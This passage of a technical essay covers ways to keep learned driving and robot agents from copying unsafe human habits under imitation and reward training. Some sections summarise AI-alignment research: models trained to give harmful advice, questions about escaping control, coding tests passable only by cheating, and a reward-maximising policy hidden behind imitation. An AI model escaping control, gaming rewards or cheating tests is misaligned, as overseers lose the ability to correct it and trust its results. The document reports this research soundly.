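Adding safe demonstrations avoids made-up actions, but people have to record the demonstrations, and it takes many to dilute a common habit. In the example, the developer would need 5,000 new stops to cut the overall rate of rolling to 10%, and 59,000 to cut it to 1%. Adding works better when combined with dropping flagged rolls. If the developer replaces each flagged roll with a recorded stop in the same situation, the rates in the data match those after relabelling.

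The new recordings should otherwise resemble the old ones. If hired drivers make all their full stops on one test route, the agent may learn to make full stops only on that route.

Hu and colleagues add human data from situations where the robot itself goes wrong. A person watches the robot and takes control when it seems about to fail, moves it back to a familiar position, completes the current step, and then ends the episode. This teaches the robot to retry. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always return to the start, it will succeed within three attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). On three real tasks, including hanging up a shirt, and one simulated task, the method outperformed earlier work with a tenth of the data-collection time. A safety driver could intervene in the same way just before the line when an agent is about to roll through a stop sign, but the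 driver would have to notice a habit that seldom looks like an imminent failure.

### Labelling careful and careless examples

A developer can label careless clips for the network instead of removing them. The policy becomes π(a | s, c), where *c* is a label such as "careful" or "careless". It trains on every clip, and after training the developer always supplies the "careful" label. The agent can then learn how a car handles on snow from drivers who rolled, without having to copy the roll.

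The robot policy in *π∗0.6* (2025) learns from demonstrations, human interventions and its own attempts, and a second network estimates whether each action was better or worse than expected. *ALIGN* (2026) describes how the system turns these estimates into positive or negative labels for the policy. Errors in the estimates carry over to the labels, so a driving system whose estimates favoured speed would label rolling stops as positive.

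The labels may also correlate with something else in the data. In the example, 308 of the 460 clips labelled "careful" show crossing traffic, so the agent could learn that "careful" means "expect other cars". The only two snow clips labelled "careful" are rolls that the checker missed.

The careless behaviour may also stay in the network, where something other than the label could bring it out. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 120-billion-parameter language model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in the "quarantine" context that the token marks. Next they trained it to give harmful advice with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

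The model gave harmful advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not the documents. Training the model with an explicit instruction to give harmful advice, then leaving the instruction out during testing, was simpler and worked better. The new token also failed to contain the harmful behaviour. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21% to 51%. The document method worked poorly on a smaller model from the same family, and using six times as many documents made the results worse.

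O'Brien and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful advice. Without intervention, nearly all answers became harmful. When the documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour and the token was present throughout reward training, the rate of harmful answers was close to zero in every run once the researchers removed the token. So a label learned beforehand can limit where a rewarded habit appears. However, this evidence comes from written advice, and a driving agent has to stop properly during reward training as well as afterwards.

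### Removing a habit from the trained policy

Retraining on corrected data is expensive, and a developer may no longer have the original recordings. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) edits the trained policy instead. In the paper's example, a robot has learned from people to hand over a knife sometimes handle-first and sometimes blade-first.

The method, MoRE, first trains a classifier to recognise which way the robot is about to act, using the policy's internal features or its planned movement. It then adjusts the policy with two losses, one that keeps it imitating the acceptable examples and another that changes it in the unwanted examples until the classifier predicts an acceptable action. MoRE applies the second loss only while the robot could still act either way, because a late change of direction tends to spoil the movement. The edit takes fewer than 500 training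 steps, after which the developer discards the classifier.

In four simulated tasks, a run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in the requested way. Editing raised the average success rate from 40% to 84%, compared with 88% for policies retrained from scratch on filtered data. Both losses were necessary. When a four-legged robot had to take a particular route, the full method succeeded in 84% of runs, the imitation loss alone in 49%, and the other loss alone in 27%. However, the robot edited with the full method failed to reach its destination in 15% of runs, while the unedited robot had always arrived by one route or the other.

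Safety also depends on how often the unwanted behaviour remains. In a task with four possible routes, a larger policy built on a vision-language model finished 87% of its runs after the edit, 59% by the requested route and 28% by an unwanted one. A rate of 28% would be far too high if the unwanted behaviour were holding a knife blade-first. Retraining on filtered data reduced the rate to 2%.

These results directly concern actions, including those of real robots, but Wang and colleagues did not follow up with reward training. The odds rule gives no reason to expect the effect of an edit to last longer than that of any other reduction in the base rate.

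### Changing what a language model reads about AI

Some researchers try to influence a language model's later behaviour by adding text about AI systems to its training data. This differs from correcting demonstrations because the added text describes how an AI behaves, rather than recording a person doing the agent's task.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text from which a keyword filter had removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model was tested on 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an acceptable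 action and a misaligned one, such as reporting a security flaw or using it to escape control. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions used to write the artificial documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

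Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered model had seen almost no discussion of such choices. This fits the concern that filtering removes a model's ability to recognise a hazard, but the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

The effect lasted through some further training. All four models were trained in the same way on example conversations and on preferences between answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. More training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left these rates about the same. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most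 of the benefit. The added text lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four points.

When Tice and colleagues trained the four models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. Good pretraining data therefore doesn't make it safe to leave harmful examples in later training data.

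Results on other values are mixed too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used 3,000 artificial documents to teach a model compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for models trained on instructions and answers, but later training on unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) did, using a model similar to the company's earlier o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on the documents about good behaviour, another on those about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. They then trained all three by reward on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The copies still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most of the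 chat tests, the first two copies scored similarly. On tests of agents, including coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The experiment used one set of documents and left out safety training, so the effect of a different mixture might last longer. Still, it is the most relevant test for developers of coding agents, and it gives little reason to expect that training on documents about well-behaved AI will make an agent check its inputs. Examples of code that includes these checks address the habit of skipping them more directly.

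Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, is now studying which starting models stay aligned through reward training. It wants models that don't try misaligned strategies, resist learning them when they are rewarded, and don't carry them over into new situations. To test this, the group is training large open models on different documents and example conversations, then training them by reward on agent tasks.

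## Choosing how closely to hold the agent to human behaviour

Even after correcting the human data, a developer has to decide how closely reward training should keep the agent to the behaviour it learned from that data. Keeping it close preserves skills and manners that the reward doesn't measure, along with any bad habits left in the data. If the agent is allowed to move further away, reward training can remove a penalised habit, but it can also remove anything else that slightly lowers the agent's reward.

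The odds rule shows this trade-off for a KL penalty with weight β. Suppose a car trained to imitate human drivers rolls through 60% of stop signs and lets merging drivers in 90% of the time. With a penalty for rolling included, the car gets 0.25 less reward for rolling than for stopping. Letting a driver in reduces its reward by 0.05 because of the lost time.

| β | Stop signs rolled through | Merging drivers let in |
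|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 77% |
| 0.02 | Under 0.01% | 42% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.01% | 6% |

No value of β gives both at most 1% rolls and at least 80% courtesy, because the limit on rolls requires a β of about 0.05 or less and the courtesy target requires at least 0.062. If the gap for rolling is doubled to 0.50, β = 0.1 meets both targets, with 1% rolls and 85% courtesy. Lowering β weakens every human tendency, so it is usually better to raise the penalty for the habit and leave β unchanged.

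### Ways of holding the agent to people

A KL penalty is only one option. The table shows how each option would affect a habit that doesn't change the reward, a habit that the reward penalises, and good conduct that slightly lowers the reward.

| Method | Habit with no effect on reward | Penalised habit | Good conduct that costs a little reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the clone, then use reward alone | Stays near its base rate or drifts | Fades if the agent tries the safe action | Fades with enough training |
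| Fixed KL penalty | Stays at its base rate | Falls by the odds rule | Partly survives |
| KL penalty that fades | Stays near its base rate | Falls further as β falls | Survives at first, then fades |
| Joint imitation and reward loss | Stays at its base rate | Falls, but a remnant persists | Mostly survives |
| Demonstrations in the replay buffer | Little direct effect | Falls, with more evidence about the safe action | Little direct protection |
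| Distance limit that widens when violations rise | Stays near its base rate | Falls until the agent meets the safety limit | Survives while the distance limit is tight |

A fading penalty protects fragile skills early in training, before the agent has earned reward for them. But as β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the agent's courtesy drops from 85% to 6%, as in the first table. Fading the penalty also doesn't correct a habit with no reward gap, because a weaker penalty doesn't give the agent a reason to change.

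In a joint loss, training maximises the average reward plus λ times the average log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions. For the stop sign, let *p* be the probability of rolling. The slope of this objective with respect to *p* is

−0.25 + λ(0.6/p − 0.4/(1 − p)).

With λ = 0.05, the slope is zero at p = 0.11, so the agent keeps rolling through 11% of signs, against 1% under a KL penalty of the same weight. To get down to 1%, the developer would have to make each roll reduce the reward by about 3 instead of 0.25. The imitation loss, like the penalty in Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play agent, grows without limit as the policy stops predicting the recorded rolls. Leaving flagged rolls out of the demonstrations used in the joint loss removes this incentive to keep rolling.

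Some algorithms learn from a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience. Adding human demonstrations to it, each with the reward it would have earned, gives the algorithm evidence about actions the agent seldom tries, without directly pushing the agent to copy the humans. If 40% of the recorded drivers stopped, the algorithm can learn the value of stopping even while its own policy almost always rolls through. This makes the buffer a good way to use demonstrations of a rare safe action.

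The last option in the table comes from *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021). Its algorithm, SPACE, is meant for a starting policy that may itself break the safety rules. In each round of training, SPACE changes the policy to earn more reward, moves it back to within a set distance of the starting policy, and then moves it to the nearest policy that meets a limit on expected violations. The allowed distance starts small and widens whenever violations have risen or reward has fallen since the previous round.

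A fixed limit on the agent's distance from human behaviour could make the safety limit impossible to meet. Reducing the rate of rolling through stop signs from 60% to 1% takes a KL divergence of about 0.86 per sign. An agent allowed only 0.1 could get no lower than 38%. SPACE increases the allowed distance until some policy can meet both limits.

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five control tasks, one of which used a human driving demonstration. They report that it had ten times fewer constraint violations and earned 40% more reward on average than earlier safe-learning algorithms. The method needs a way to measure each hazard, so it can't correct a habit that nobody has listed. It also limits the agent's total distance from human behaviour over all situations, so when the limit is loosened, the agent can change how it merges as well as how it stops.

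A developer can also set a minimum similarity to human behaviour instead of a maximum distance from it. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated racing driver trained to go as fast as possible while keeping its similarity to professional drivers above a set minimum. Training adjusts the weight on imitation to maintain that minimum, so nobody has to choose the weight by hand. Race engineers want to test cars with a realistic driver, so they want the agent to keep the professionals' habits. For an agent trained on ordinary traffic, the same minimum could preserve unsafe habits such as rolling through stop signs.

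### What the driving experiments found

BC-SAC, the method in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combines imitation and reward in a joint loss and also replays demonstrations. The demonstrations came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked segments by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. Training alternated between imitation and reward, with one imitation update for every eight reward updates.

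The table shows results for agents trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance the agent covers along the route as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in a simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
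| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 40% fewer than training on reward alone. Across all segments MGAIL did slightly better, so adding the reward helped mainly where human examples were scarce. BC-SAC also drove a shorter distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving less safe.

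The kinds of failure are more informative about human conduct. The researchers sorted 40 failures from BC-SAC and 40 from MGAIL. Seven of BC-SAC's failures involved entering the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none of MGAIL's. The reward had no term for lanes, and BC-SAC seems to have lost some of the lane discipline it had learned from people. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, compared with six of MGAIL's, a replayed car hit the agent after the agent had departed from the recorded drive. Some of those collisions might not happen among drivers who could react. The sample is small, but it fits the odds rule's prediction that reward training erodes good conduct that earns no reward.

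In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of imitation and reward training. They first trained a driving policy to imitate 2,000 hours of expert driving, then continued training it in photorealistic reconstructions of 3,968 busy road scenes and tested it in 337 others.

| Reward updates per imitation update | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
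| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.238 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.274 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.257 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.323 |
| Reward only | 14.3% | 0.345 |

All five versions started from the same clone, so the last row shows the effect of training that clone further with reward alone. This was safer than further imitation, and a mix of the two was safer still. The best ratio is uncertain because the difference between ratios of four and eight is about 12 collisions in 337 scenes, which could be chance.

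Gao and colleagues also built some imitation into the reward by penalising the car for straying too far from the expert's path or heading. A car that rolls through a stop sign has the same path and heading as one that stops, so neither penalty would discourage rolling. The experiment is good evidence that a mixture reduces collisions, but it doesn't show whether a mixture affects how the car behaves at stop signs.

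When Grislain and colleagues added a reward term, collisions fell only slightly, but they held the agent much more closely to human behaviour, with a weight of 1 on cloning and 0.05 on reward. The weights in these three studies aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the size of the rewards and on how each algorithm updates the agent. A developer therefore can't reuse a ratio that worked for someone else's car and has to try several values, measuring both the unsafe habit and the humanlike behaviour at each.

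### When the human example is wrong

Mixing imitation with reward works best when good human driving also earns a high reward. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) studied oversteer, where good human driving doesn't earn a high reward. The rear tyres lose their grip and the car turns more than the driver intended. Recovering takes careful pedal control and steering against the skid, which few drivers can do well, so even skilled people give poor demonstrations.

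Their argument concerns a single situation. Let Q(a) be the total reward expected after action *a*. Suppose the demonstrator's action has a lower Q than the best one. Moving a small probability ε from the demonstrator's action to the best action raises the expected reward by

ε × [Q(best) − Q(demonstrated)].

The reward update therefore makes the demonstrated action less likely, while the imitation update makes it more likely. A joint loss produces a compromise between the two, such as the 11% rate of rolling stops in the stop-sign example. Lee and Kong show that adding a bonus for resembling the demonstrations has the same problem.

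They also object to training in stages, because if the agent first copies poor driving, reward training has to undo it, which can require large and unstable updates. Their method, QC-SAC, aims to learn from imperfect demonstrations without this conflict. They report that it did much better than existing methods in simulated skids with obstacles ahead, including when they connected the simulator to real steering hardware.

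The argument applies whenever a demonstrated action earns less reward than an available alternative. This includes rolling stops when a full stop earns more reward, even though a driver who rolls usually has the skill to stop. If the reward favours rolling, both updates make the habit more likely.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a case for training the imitation and reward parts separately. They found a driver in the NAVSIM dataset travelling the wrong way in Singapore and another turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. They argue that reward training after imitation can make the agent drift from good driving, yet still leave it limited by its starting policy. Alternating imitation and reward updates in one network, as RAD does, can produce the conflict that Lee and Kong describe.

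PaIR-Drive has an imitation branch that learns to predict the human's path and a reward branch that learns to improve on a path. During training, the reward branch starts from the recorded human path and tries changes such as moving left or slowing down, and a simulator scores the results. On the road, the imitation branch supplies the starting path, and another network estimates which of the proposed paths would score best.

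Lian and colleagues tested the reward branch on scenes in which the human driver had scored below 80 out of 100. Given the human's path, the branch raised the average score from 50.0 to 60.8. The traffic-light score rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and the lane-keeping score from 46.2 to 66.5. One of the comfort scores fell from 56.6 to 49.3. The branch corrected some bad human driving but left a lot uncorrected, as the traffic-light score of 77.5 shows.

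Using separate branches for imitation and reward keeps the two objectives from pushing the same weights in opposite directions. The agent still starts from a path learned from human drivers, however, and its final choice depends on the scorer. If the scorer does not account for stop signs, the agent can copy the human habit of rolling through them.

### AlphaStar and the useless clicks

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game in which players build economies and command armies in real time. DeepMind kept AlphaStar's play close to human play throughout reward training, and a critic later claimed that this left it with a useless human habit.

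In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. During reward training, the agent received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a KL penalty for departing from this imitation-trained version. In some games, it also earned reward for building the same things in the same order as a human player.

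The team used human data to help the agent explore, because a new strategy in StarCraft can take thousands of correct actions before it works, and a half-learned version usually loses. In a simplified test with one map and one pairing of armies, the team added each use of human data one at a time. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
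|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning, with no reward training | 936 |
| Start from the clone, then reward training | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

An agent that started from the clone and then dropped the human data scored only 84 points higher than cloning alone. Adding the KL penalty raised the score by another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it. This is strong evidence that, for exploration, it helps to keep the agent close to human behaviour after the start of training.

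The dispute about clicking began with AlphaStar's December 2018 matches against two professionals. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gave the agent's average rate as about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 and 678 for its opponents, and attributed the low rate partly to the agent's imitation of human games. A later clarification added that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

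As Boing Boing reported, a writer named Pietikäinen claimed that AlphaStar had learned "spam clicking" from people, who often click repeatedly to no purpose, and could not unlearn it. On this account, DeepMind wanted to limit the agent to human speeds, but useless clicks would have used up the allowance. So DeepMind set a generous limit, and the agent used the spare actions for superhuman bursts in battle.

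A reader replying in *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* pointed out that this conjecture's author had called it "pure speculation" and himself "a layman". The reader also objected that the author could have checked the public replays, and asked why he counted all of AlphaStar's clicks as useful while discounting half of the humans'. The fast clicks can't have been useless spam and also explain the victories.

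In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought the claim that AlphaStar won through superior speed and accuracy was mostly correct, but harder to establish than it looked. This supports the complaint about speed, but not the explanation that the agent couldn't unlearn a habit.

DeepMind's later version makes the explanation less convincing. It was limited to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and its peak rates were well below those of humans. It still started from human games and kept the KL penalty, yet DeepMind (2019) reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players. An agent trained from human data could therefore play well under a strict limit. But the limit ignored duplicate actions, so the agent could still have repeated clicks freely. Counting repeated clicks in the clone and the final agent would test the explanation directly.

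The odds rule makes the habit plausible. A useless click doesn't affect who wins, so its reward gap is about zero, and a KL penalty would keep it at the human rate. Once a limit makes the useless click replace a useful one, the gap becomes negative and the habit should shrink.

Commenters at the time suggested two fixes. The first was for DeepMind to give the agent a tiny penalty for each click. Under the odds rule, if half of all clicks were useless, a penalty of three times β for each useless click would cut their share to about 5%. The second was to remove from the recordings any clicks that repeat an order or that the player cancels before the unit has moved. Either fix would let DeepMind keep the rest of the human data.

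Keeping AlphaStar close to human play also had a benefit. The interface let it select groups of units more freely than a person can, but Vinyals and colleagues report that it didn't seem to exploit this, because of what it had learned from people.

### How long to clone before reward training

How long the developer trains the clone also affects the later hold. A network trained for long enough on a finite set of recordings can memorise what each driver did instead of learning how often people roll. Its entropy then falls, meaning it puts nearly all its probability on one action in each situation.

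Low entropy can keep reward training from finding a safe alternative. Suppose extra cloning cuts the probability of stopping at a junction from 40% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one stop in a group of eight attempts then falls from 98% to 0.8%. Even with enough attempts to reach the optimum, a penalty that would have reduced rolling through from 60% to 1% would leave it at 87%, because the starting odds of rolling through are so much higher.

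Prolonged cloning can also make an agent more certain of a safe action. The developer should therefore save several versions of the clone during training and measure the probability of the safe action in each, particularly in situations where people usually take the unsafe one. The version with the lowest prediction error may be a poor starting point for reward training. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that a policy that starts with low entropy may never explore.

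### Why staying close to a clone may not keep an agent safe

Holding an agent close to human behaviour may preserve bad habits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may also fail to prevent behaviour that no human would show.

A clone only estimates what people do. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because its data don't rule them out. Suppose a clone gives a 0.1% chance to passing a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. If this earns 0.5 more reward than waiting and β is 0.05, the odds rule predicts that the trained agent will do it 96% of the time. The KL penalty stays finite because it is measured from the clone's 0.1%, whereas it would be infinite if measured from drivers who would never do this.

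Their theorem applies this to an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the humans well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. The past data can't distinguish the two. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight.

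An agent that switches to maximising reward after the new event therefore incurs a KL penalty only once, for at most about 14 nats (the natural-log unit of KL). At β = 0.05, this reduces its reward by 0.69. A strategy that adds 0.05 in reward per trip would make up for that in 14 trips. More human data helps very little, because new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. The safe limit on KL grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound.

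Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. They had trouble finding a suitable fixed penalty, so they capped the KL divergence of each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies, after which the untrained model also gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the 20-nat teacher to the untrained model only 11% of the time, and the 10-nat teacher 15% of the time. The effect didn't weaken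 in longer conversations, so behaviour can change a lot even when the average KL per token is small.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Getting close to the maximum reward must be dangerous, and the agent must be capable enough to find a strategy that does so. The imitator is an ideal that nobody can build. The theorem proves that a bad policy with a small penalty exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. It also treats everything the agent does as one long history. If a driving agent's memory resets before every trip, the agent incurs the penalty again each time, and in the example the penalty of 0.69 is far more than the 0.05 it would gain. The Mixtral experiment confirms that reward training can exploit simple patterns to which a model assigns low probability, but silence is a mild failure and the experiment didn't test whether dangerous strategies are simple.

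Changing the measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. If the developer instead limits total variation, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely. This is true even with a perfect copy of the humans.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As long as the set includes the true model, no action gets more probability than the human would give it, so staying close to the imitator also means staying close to the human. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently. Several separately trained networks might approximate it, but the researchers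 hesitate to rely on such an approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic.

The cautious imitator would help only with hazards that people avoid. Suppose three plausible models put the chance of a driver crossing into the oncoming lane at 0, 0.1% and 1%. The imitator would use the lowest estimate, 0, and never cross. If the same models put the chance of rolling through a stop sign at 55%, 60% and 65%, it would use 55%, and the car would still roll through most stop signs.

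## Removing unsafe driving habits with rule-based rewards

To remove a habit that most drivers share, the developer needs a reward that penalizes it. Plan-R1, a driving planner built by Tang and colleagues, is a useful example because its training data contained a known habit, speeding, and the team measured speeding before and after reward training.

### How Plan-R1 learns

The first-stage network predicts how every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian will move over the next half-second. It has about 5 million parameters and was trained on a million driving scenes.

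For the second stage, the team made two copies of this network. One drives the car and continues to learn, while the other stays frozen and controls all the other road users. The frozen copy predicts their next movements from everything that has happened in the scene, so if the learning car brakes early, the simulated car behind it can brake too. In each of 100,000 scenes, the learning copy tries four trajectories, and a program scores them by fixed rules. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 keeps the learning copy near the original network.

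The reward at each step is

R = safe × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 2 × speed + 1 × progress) / 10.

"Safe" is 1 if the car is on the drivable area and touches no road user or obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The time-to-collision score is 1 if the car always stays at least a minimum time away from a possible crash, and the comfort score is 1 if it doesn't accelerate or turn too sharply. The speed score falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the car goes further over the speed limit. Progress is the distance the car covers along its route as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

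A crash therefore reduces the reward for that step to zero, however comfortable or fast the driving is, while speeding only lowers it. Suppose the recorded driver sped and covered 110 metres where a lawful driver would have covered 100. An agent that does the same and gets half marks for speed earns (5 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.90. An agent that keeps to the limit earns 0.99, because it gets full marks for speed and loses little for progress, where it scores 100/110 = 0.91. The reward gap is −0.09, so training discourages speeding.

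Without the speed term, the remaining weights add up to 8. The speeding agent would then receive a slightly higher reward than the lawful one, 1.00 compared with 0.99. The reward measures progress against a human who was speeding, even though it contains no instruction to copy people.

### What happened to the speeding

In one test scene, the recorded human driver exceeded the speed limit. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, two planners trained only on human driving, also sped, while Plan-R1 kept to the limit. The comparison below is stronger evidence because it covers a whole set of test scenes and starts from the same clone each time. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

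| Training | Speed compliance | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall, replayed traffic | Overall, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 96.57 | 94.83 | 91.64 | 85.61 | 82.81 |
| Clone, then standard GRPO | 99.65 | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.65 | 88.35 |
| Clone, then GRPO with changed scaling | 99.45 | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 | 90.04 |

Standard GRPO removed about nine-tenths of the shortfall in speed compliance, but the collision score fell by almost a point. With the changed scaling, speed compliance was nearly as high and the collision score rose well above the clone's.

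The collision scores are consistent with a test of 261 scenes in which some collisions received half marks. If the test was scored this way, the fall under standard GRPO is equivalent to only two and a half scenes, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two kinds of scaling is equivalent to nine scenes, which is more convincing but still comes from a small test.

Tang and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward missing. Without the speed term, speed compliance ended at 92.29, below the clone's 96.57, and progress rose to 98.02. Reward training had made the human habit of speeding worse, as the odds rule predicts when the unsafe action gets more reward. Without the progress term, the car was slightly less likely to crash or speed, but its progress score fell to 68.95. A developer therefore needs to reward progress, but also to penalize each shortcut by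 more than the reward for the progress it gains.

The tests always executed the planner's most probable movement, so a good speed score doesn't show how much probability the planner still gave to speeding, or how easily further training might bring the habit back.

### Why the usual scaling hid the crashes

Tang and colleagues attribute the fall in the collision score to standard GRPO dividing by each group's standard deviation. In one group of four attempts, for example, three might earn 1 while the fourth crashes and earns 0. In another, three might earn 1 while the fourth earns 0.98 because it is uncomfortable for a tenth of the drive.

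| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Bad attempt after dividing | Bad attempt after centring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | −1.73 | −0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.00866 | −1.73 | −0.015 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the crash and the mild discomfort the same advantage, so training discourages them equally. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the crash counts 50 times as much.

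The effect on training also depends on how common each kind of group is. After cloning, nearly 80% of the groups in Plan-R1's training contained no safety violation. Suppose that, of every 100 groups, 80 resemble the discomfort example and 20 resemble the crash example. Under standard scaling, the crashes account for 20% of the total advantage on bad attempts. With centring alone, they account for 15 (20 × 0.75) of a total of 16.2, or 93%.

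The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose a share α of the rewards in a group are zero because of violations, and the others have mean *m* and variance *v*. The variance of the whole group is

(1 − α)v + α(1 − α)m².

This exceeds *v* whenever (1 − α)m² is greater than *v*. In Plan-R1's data, α was below 0.3 and *m* above 0.8, so (1 − α)m² was at least 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.448. The variance of rewards between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Violations therefore always increase the spread in such a group, and dividing by the spread weakens the signal the developer cares about most.

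Plan-R1 uses variance-decoupled GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the same constant for every group. With a constant of 0.1, the crash in the example gets an advantage of −7.5 and the discomfort −0.15. In training, this method reduced the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7%. A smaller constant strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as lowering β does, so a developer has to choose the constant and β together.

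Another option is to scale rewards across the whole training batch, so that the penalty for a crash stays in proportion to the penalties for minor faults elsewhere in the batch. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, where they trained simulated road users by imitation and then by reward. However, their reward penalises each road user for its distance from the recorded human position, as well as for collisions. That suits their purpose, which is to create realistic traffic for testing other planners, but a car trained with the same reward would lose reward for falling behind a speeding human.

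### What the rules and the simulator leave out

Plan-R1's reward has no term for stop signs or traffic lights. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction gets slightly more reward for progress and no penalty, so the training that reduced speeding could make rolling stops more common. The developer would have to add a rule for stop signs and a way to identify which sign applies to the car's lane.

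The developer also has to decide whether breaking the new rule should reduce the whole reward to zero. Multiplying by zero works well for violations that nothing should excuse, but it makes them all equally bad. A car that swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a collision leaves the drivable area and earns zero for that step, the same as if it had crashed. Similarly, if crossing the centre line always earned zero, the car might learn to wait indefinitely behind a lorry that has broken down in a narrow street. Rules with legitimate exceptions need either a limited penalty or a separate term that recognises the exception.

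The planner also did better when other road users reacted to it during training. Tang and colleagues' planner scored 90.04 in reactive test traffic after training with the frozen copy, but 87.44 after training among vehicles that replayed their recorded paths. A clone twice the size, without reward training, scored only 84.94, so the improvement didn't come simply from using two networks.

Peng and colleagues explain that if a cautious planner brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the replayed car behind may run into it. If the recorded driver rolled through a stop sign and the agent stops fully, as the developer wants, a replayed car could hit it from behind. The penalty would teach the agent that stopping causes crashes.

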